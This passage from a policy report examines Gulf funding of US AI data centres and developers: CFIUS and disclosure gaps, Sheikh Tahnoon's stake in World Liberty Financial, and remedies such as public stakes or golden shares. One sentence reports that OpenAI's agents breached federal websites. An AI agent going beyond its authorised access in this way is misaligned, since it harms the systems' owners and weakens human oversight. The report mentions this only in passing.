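How much this matters depends on what the computers are used for. G42 and its partners mostly describe the campus as a place for inference, which means running finished models to answer users. AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company press release, mentions "low-latency inferencing for the wider region". The redesign also suggests inference, because a training run works best on chips wired closely together, while users don't care whether their answers come from one site or six.

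The first phase is nonetheless big enough to train a frontier model. An Nvidia rack of 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts could power roughly 100,000 chips, the equivalent of at least 200,000 H100s. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second. At 15 to 35 per cent of peak, the range Denain and Wu assume, the phase could perform 3 to 7 × 10^26 operations in four months. On their cost assumptions, that is at least as large as the most expensive run in Epoch AI's public estimates. No one has announced a plan to use the phase this way, and a 35,000-chip allowance like G42's would fill only about a third of it.

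A site that serves users holds copies of current models, so a thief with access to the machines' memory could take one. If the site fails, the operator can send users elsewhere and accept slower answers. A training site also holds models that haven't been fully tested and the methods for making them. The host country could delay a developer's next model by cutting the power, and could reach a dangerous model before the developer's safety staff had decided what to do with it. Security conditions should therefore be stricter for training, but none of the published terms for the UAE or Qatar distinguishes between the two uses.

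The line between training and inference is also getting harder to draw. Reinforcement learning is now much of the work on a new model, and most of its computing goes to generating the model's attempts at tasks, which looks much like answering users. An operator could do this work in a data centre built for inference at night, when customer demand is lower. To rule this out, BIS would have to ask OpenAI and Oracle what jobs they run there, as well as who their customers are.

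## Who can hold the financiers to account?

American officials can ask OpenAI and Oracle what they run in Abu Dhabi, because both companies answer to American law. It is harder to question the funds that pay for the machines. Voters and legislators need to know who owns what and have some way to act on their objections. Emiratis have little chance of doing either, so accountability depends mostly on Congress and on American disclosure rules and foreign investment reviews.

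### What state funds promise to reveal

In 2008, when Western governments feared that state funds were buying companies for political reasons, 26 countries with such funds agreed on 24 voluntary rules called the Santiago Principles. Under the principles, a fund should publish its purpose, legal structure, relationship with its government and general approach to voting its shares. It should invest on financial grounds and disclose any other motives. It should not use government secrets or influence to gain an advantage over private investors.

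Nobody enforces the Santiago Principles, and sovereign wealth funds largely assess their own compliance. None of the 24 principles requires a fund to list its investments, though Norway's oil fund lists its own. Mubadala, one of MGX's founders, belongs to the forum that maintains the principles, but its membership doesn't bind MGX. The principles also include a clear division of roles between a fund and its government, which is hard to reconcile with MGX's chairman also being the UAE's national security adviser.

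### What a listing reveals

American securities law is compulsory, but it tells the public much more about listed companies than about private ones.

| Filing | Who files it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | A company selling shares to the public | Who owns more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares |
| Schedule 13D or 13G | An investor that passes 5 per cent of a listed class of voting shares | The size of the stake and, on a 13D, the investor's plans |
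| Form 13F | A manager with at least $100 million in US-listed shares | Its holdings at the end of each quarter, up to 45 days later |
| Form D | A company selling shares privately under the usual exemption | The amount raised and the number of investors, but not their names |

The 5 per cent disclosure threshold was low enough to catch large investors when companies were smaller. At Anthropic's listing price, 5 per cent of its ordinary voting shares would cost about $50 billion, as much as MGX raised for its first fund. Even if MGX owns 3 per cent of Anthropic, the top of the range estimated earlier, it would hold about 4.5 per cent of those shares, so the threshold would not require it to disclose its stake.

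The quarterly list is more promising. If MGX counts as a manager under the rule, then by mid-February 2027 it would have to report the listed Anthropic shares it held at the end of December. Mubadala already files such lists. MGX's list would show the number and value of the shares, but not any side agreement with Anthropic.

OpenAI's investors face no such duty while the company stays private. Anthropic was in the same position until November 2026, and in June of that year Biddle wrote that people seldom publicly acknowledged Abu Dhabi's stake. Project companies reveal even less, because their lenders usually read the accounts under confidentiality agreements. Outsiders learn about them mainly when a listed company such as Broadcom has to report a large guarantee in its own accounts. A 2021 law would have made most small American companies tell the Treasury, but not the public, who owned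 them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so the owners of a new Delaware company can now stay hidden from both the Treasury and the public.

### When Washington reviews a small stake

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, checks foreign purchases for national security risks. It can impose conditions on a deal or advise the president to block it.

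CFIUS can review any purchase that gives a foreign investor control of an American business, even if the investor buys less than half the shares. A holding of 10 per cent or less of the votes is exempt from this test if the investor is purely passive. Since 2020 the committee has also been able to review smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier developer probably qualifies. For these companies there is no minimum size, and the test is whether the investor gets at least one of three things:

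- a seat on the board, or the right to attend as an observer or nominate a director;
- access to technical information that is not public;
- a say in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares.

Ordinary accounts and forecasts do not count as technical information.

Telling CFIUS about a deal is mostly voluntary. An investor must file at least 30 days before closing if it is buying 25 per cent or more of the votes in such a company and a foreign government owns 49 per cent or more of the investor. Investors must also file for some deals involving technology that would need a licence to be exported to them.

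MGX's stake in Anthropic appears to fall outside all of this. Amodei promised that Gulf investment would be "purely financial", which is almost exactly the kind of holding that CFIUS leaves alone. Its rules therefore don't cover the soft power that worried him, such as a private phone call from a fund that might join the next round, because the call gives the fund no formal right. It is not publicly known whether MGX has an observer's seat at OpenAI, which would make its investment there reviewable.

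The law also keeps CFIUS filings confidential, so the public usually cannot tell whether a review took place. Congress receives more information, but only after the review.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has become more welcoming to Gulf money. In March 2025 it approved G42's investment in Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, and in May the Treasury announced a fast track for investors it already knew. *American National Security for Sale*, a staff report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats, lists both among ten decisions that benefited the UAE. A faster review is reasonable for a fund that has answered the same questions several times. But the president appointed most of the people who run CFIUS, and by then the chairman of both G42 and MGX had a large stake in a company the president partly owned.

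### A sheikh's stake in the president's company

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons founded in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, who became his Middle East envoy. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two lieutenants of Sheikh Tahnoon, both of whom held senior positions at G42, signed a contract to invest $500 million for 49 per cent of the company. World Liberty confirmed the deal to Fortune (Weiss, 2026, *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*). Senate Banking Democrats, relying mainly on The Wall Street Journal, say the initial payments included at least $187 million to Trump family entities and $31 million to the Witkoffs. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and Martin Edelman, its general counsel, joined World Liberty's board.

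In a separate deal a few months later, MGX bought a $2 billion stake in Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, and paid in USD1, a stablecoin that World Liberty had just launched. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer puts the dollars it receives into safe assets, such as US government debt, and usually keeps the interest. The value of USD1 in circulation rose from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion. Bloomberg estimated that a 4 per cent return on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million. MGX could have paid in ordinary dollars, which would have earned the family nothing.

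The White House told Fortune that there are "no conflicts of interest" because Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the arrangement, describes the trust's terms in *Conflict Coin*. Trump can revoke the trust, he is its only beneficiary, and his son Donald Jr. is its only trustee. Through the trust, Trump owns 70 per cent of a company that holds about 38 per cent of World Liberty, giving him an indirect stake of roughly 27 per cent. His son's management may keep him out of daily decisions, but the profits are still his. Warren, citing Trump's financial disclosure, said he had made $263 million from the Emirati deal.

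Trump has said he did not know about the sale when it was signed, according to the crypto news site The Defiant. The public did not know either until The Wall Street Journal reported it on 31 January 2026, more than a year after the signing. In the meantime, the US government announced the Abu Dhabi campus and approved G42's first large purchase of chips. Members of Congress who questioned those decisions did not know then that G42's chairman was in business with the president's family.

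The ownership of World Liberty became clearer largely by accident. When Justin Sun, a crypto billionaire, sued the company, it argued that its foreign owners put the case outside the federal court's jurisdiction. In support, it filed a list of 22 people and entities in its chain of ownership, including two investment vehicles that led to the UAE. *State of WLFI* (WLFireside, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the company, notes that the list gives no percentages.

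In August 2026 the Journal reported that Tahnoon and his co-investors also held 49 per cent of the company through which World Liberty was seeking a banking licence, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). The federal bank regulator had given preliminary approval a few weeks earlier. Warren had asked the regulator's head in February to show her the unredacted application, and he said he would consider it, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

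### Did it buy chips?

Warren called the July 2026 export rule "corrupt" on the day Commerce announced it, and in August she sent Lutnick seven questions, including whether his department had analysed the risk of chips reaching China and whether other departments had objected. Her letter, on the Senate Banking Committee's website, cites a Politico report that officials overruled career staff who had advised against the change. Warren also wrote that the UAE is the only country in its new export group that belongs to none of the international export-control regimes.

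In a letter two weeks later, House Democrats asked Lutnick more directly whether he had ever discussed export rules for the UAE with World Liberty or the Trump family (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, had testified in July that he himself had not, but he did not answer for Lutnick.

The administration says the UAE earned the change, mainly by helping against Iran. World Liberty told Fortune it was "100% false" that its deal was connected to the chip decisions.

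| Claim | How well the public record supports it |
|---|---|
| Tahnoon's side bought 49 per cent of World Liberty | Confirmed by the company |
| MGX paid for its Binance stake in USD1 | Announced by World Liberty |
| Trump profited from World Liberty | In his own financial disclosure |
| Commerce staff warned against the July rule | Reported by Politico |
| Officials discussed World Liberty when deciding on chips | No public evidence |
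| The investment influenced the decisions | Inferred from who benefited and when |

CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* noted that the rule itself contains no sign of such influence, but officials with such a motive would be unlikely to state it in a regulation. Any evidence would be in messages, calendars and testimony.

The timing argument is also weaker than the Democrats' list of ten decisions suggests. One of the ten, ending the diffusion rule, removed the caps on about 120 countries. The list also leaves out decisions that disappointed Abu Dhabi, such as the delay to the first licences and G42's small first allowance. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* says officials probably wanted to revive stalled AI investments and reward a wartime ally, and that the family's financial ties may also have helped. That is a fair reading of the public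 evidence. The war and the investment promises are enough to explain the July rule, but they do not rule out the financial ties as a third motive.

American law does not resolve the question. A criminal law bars most federal officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, but it exempts the president. The Constitution forbids officeholders to accept payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Lawsuits claimed that Trump's hotel income in his first term broke this rule, but the Supreme Court ordered the cases dismissed as moot after he left office, so they never produced a final ruling. A court would also have to decide whether a sheikh who invests through a private company counts as a foreign state.

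### When the state is owner and regulator

Sheikh Tahnoon's investment gives the president a private financial interest in a foreign partner. If the government owned shares in AI companies, the Treasury would have a financial interest in the companies it is supposed to control. The profit would belong to taxpayers, which is a large ethical difference, but officials could still be reluctant to act against those companies.

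Intel is the closest precedent. In August 2025 the government took about 10 per cent of the chip maker for $8.9 billion, mostly in grants it had awarded but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. The Commerce Department, which holds the shares, also decides which chips Intel's competitors may export. Stan reports that Trump told TIME the stake had made the government about "$60 billion". If that figure is right, a policy that cut Intel's share price by a tenth would now cost the public about $7 billion on paper.

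The US government owns no shares in Nvidia but collects the 25 per cent charge on its chip sales to China. The Constitution bans taxes on exports, and export law bans fees for licence applications, which helps explain why the charge is an import duty. In *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal* (2026), Miles Taylor, a former official and a critic of Trump, reports testimony by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that Trump opened negotiations over the rate at 50 per cent and Huang offered 15.

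Taylor estimates that the government may have received nearly $1 billion, which implies almost $4 billion of sales. The government's share equals about an hour of federal spending, so it is unlikely to have decided China policy by itself. The worse problem is that, according to Taylor, nobody in the administration has said where the money went. Earning money from a security rule also encourages bargaining over how much to charge.

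### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon put heavy pressure on Anthropic in 2026 without owning any of the company. When Anthropic kept its limits on military use of Claude, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems.

The courts have since divided over the government's power to do this. According to a November briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

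A 5 per cent shareholding carries few votes, so it would have added almost nothing to the threat of lost contracts. It might even have restrained the government, because taxpayers would have shared any loss in the company's value. The stake would have been worth $48 billion at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, so a blacklisting that cut that valuation by a tenth would have cost taxpayers nearly $5 billion.

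The same restraint would apply when the government had a good reason to act, because an official who stopped the release of a dangerous model would also reduce the value of the public's shares. Ownership therefore makes the state gentler with a developer, whether the state is punishing it for refusing to help with surveillance or enforcing a safety rule.

### How much would a shareholding weaken enforcement?

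This effect grows with the size of the stake. Suppose a regulator fines a developer $1 billion. If the government owns 5 per cent, private shareholders bear $950 million of the fine, and its deterrent effect is almost unchanged. If the government owns half, as Sanders proposes, they bear only $500 million, and the regulator would have to double the fine to cost them $1 billion.

The Treasury already taxes developers' profits, so a 5 per cent stake adds little financially to the conflict of interest the government has with every large company. But tax revenue from one firm is hard to see, while a share price changes every day and a president can boast about it. Trump's remark about Intel suggests that he follows the share price.

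*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared publicly and privately owned American power plants, hospitals and water utilities to test whether regulators go easier on public owners. The public facilities were more likely to break clean-air and drinking-water laws and less likely to be punished for it. This is good evidence that public ownership can weaken enforcement. But those facilities belonged wholly to governments, many of them local, so the findings are weaker evidence about a small federal holding in a privately managed company.

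Supporters of public stakes can argue that a shareholder learns things a regulator doesn't. The U.S. government would need special terms to see test results, because ordinary shares don't give access to them. It could also ask for a "golden share", which carries a veto over named decisions. It obtained one in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the firm. A golden share in an AI developer could let it veto the release of a model that failed an agreed test.

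Congress could give a regulator the same veto by law. This would be better than a golden share because it would cover every developer, including any that refused to sell shares, and a company could challenge misuse of the veto in court under published standards. A golden share would be quicker to obtain if Congress could not agree. Either way, much would depend on whether officials wanted to use the power. After OpenAI's agents breached federal websites, Trump threatened AI companies with penalties "not going to be acceptable to them", but he also repeated his opposition to AI regulation.

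### Four remedies

| Remedy | Hidden foreign stakes | Officials' private interests | State as owner and regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate holding body | No effect | Useful if an independent trustee sells the assets | Useful if the president cannot dismiss its members |
| Non-voting shares | Can make stakes harder to see | No effect | Remove the votes but not the interest in profit |
| Disclosure duties | The most direct remedy | Reveal a conflict before a decision | Reveal votes and payments |
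| Congressional inquiry | Can obtain private contracts | The best test of motive | Exposes pressure after the event |

A separate holding body keeps the people who vote the shares apart from the people who write the rules. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York used this arrangement after it rescued the insurer AIG in 2008. It received almost 80 per cent of the company and gave the voting power to three outside trustees to avoid a conflict with its work as a bank supervisor. The trustees could vote independently, but the government still wanted AIG's value to recover. Sanders's commission would separate these roles in a similar way, though its members would also have to promote public safety.

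Private interests need a blind trust, in which an independent trustee sells the original assets and does not tell the owner what replaces them. Handing World Liberty to another trustee without selling it would not help, because Trump would still know what he owned. WLFireside reports that a crypto bill that failed in the Senate in September would have let a president keep the economic value of such businesses through a qualified blind trust. Selling the stake would end the conflict, but Congress could force a president to sell only by passing a new law, which he could veto.

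Non-voting shares are easy to issue, and Amazon and Google already own them in Anthropic. They are a sensible way to limit a foreign fund's formal influence. But the 5 per cent reporting rule covers only voting shares, so a fund that gave up its votes could hold a much larger stake without filing under that rule. A government that wants to limit a fund's influence and also make its stake public has to require disclosure separately.

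Congress could pass a simple disclosure rule requiring every frontier developer, listed or private, to name each investor tied to a foreign government, the size of its stake and any special rights. American universities already have to report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year, but OpenAI can accept billions without naming the source. The rule could also cover project companies and require officials to disclose any sale of a family business to a foreign official. Some investors would dislike the publicity and offer a slightly lower price, but developers can probably afford that, given how many buyers Anthropic attracted.

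Disclosure cannot show why an official made a decision. Congress can demand the records, but Republicans control its hearings and subpoenas until January 2027. Without Republican support, Democrats have depended on requests. When Warren and Senator Elissa Slotkin asked the State Department's inspector general to investigate the roles of Sacks and Witkoff in the Emirati chip deals, the reply contained no commitment to investigate, according to Middle East Eye.

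The new majority has started to prepare. On 18 November, Democrats on the main House investigative committee told Eric Trump to preserve World Liberty's records (Oversight Democrats, 2026). They could also call witnesses from the Commerce Department. Former department officials allege that it failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*.

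Congress can subpoena the American side of these deals, including World Liberty, OpenAI and Lutnick, but it has no practical way to make the Emirati side's Sheikh Tahnoon testify. Even the American records may take years to get. In April 2019 the same committee subpoenaed Trump's accountants for his financial records, and the litigation wasn't settled until September 2022. If a subpoena issued in early 2027 took as long, the records would arrive in mid-2030, more than a year after Trump's term ends.
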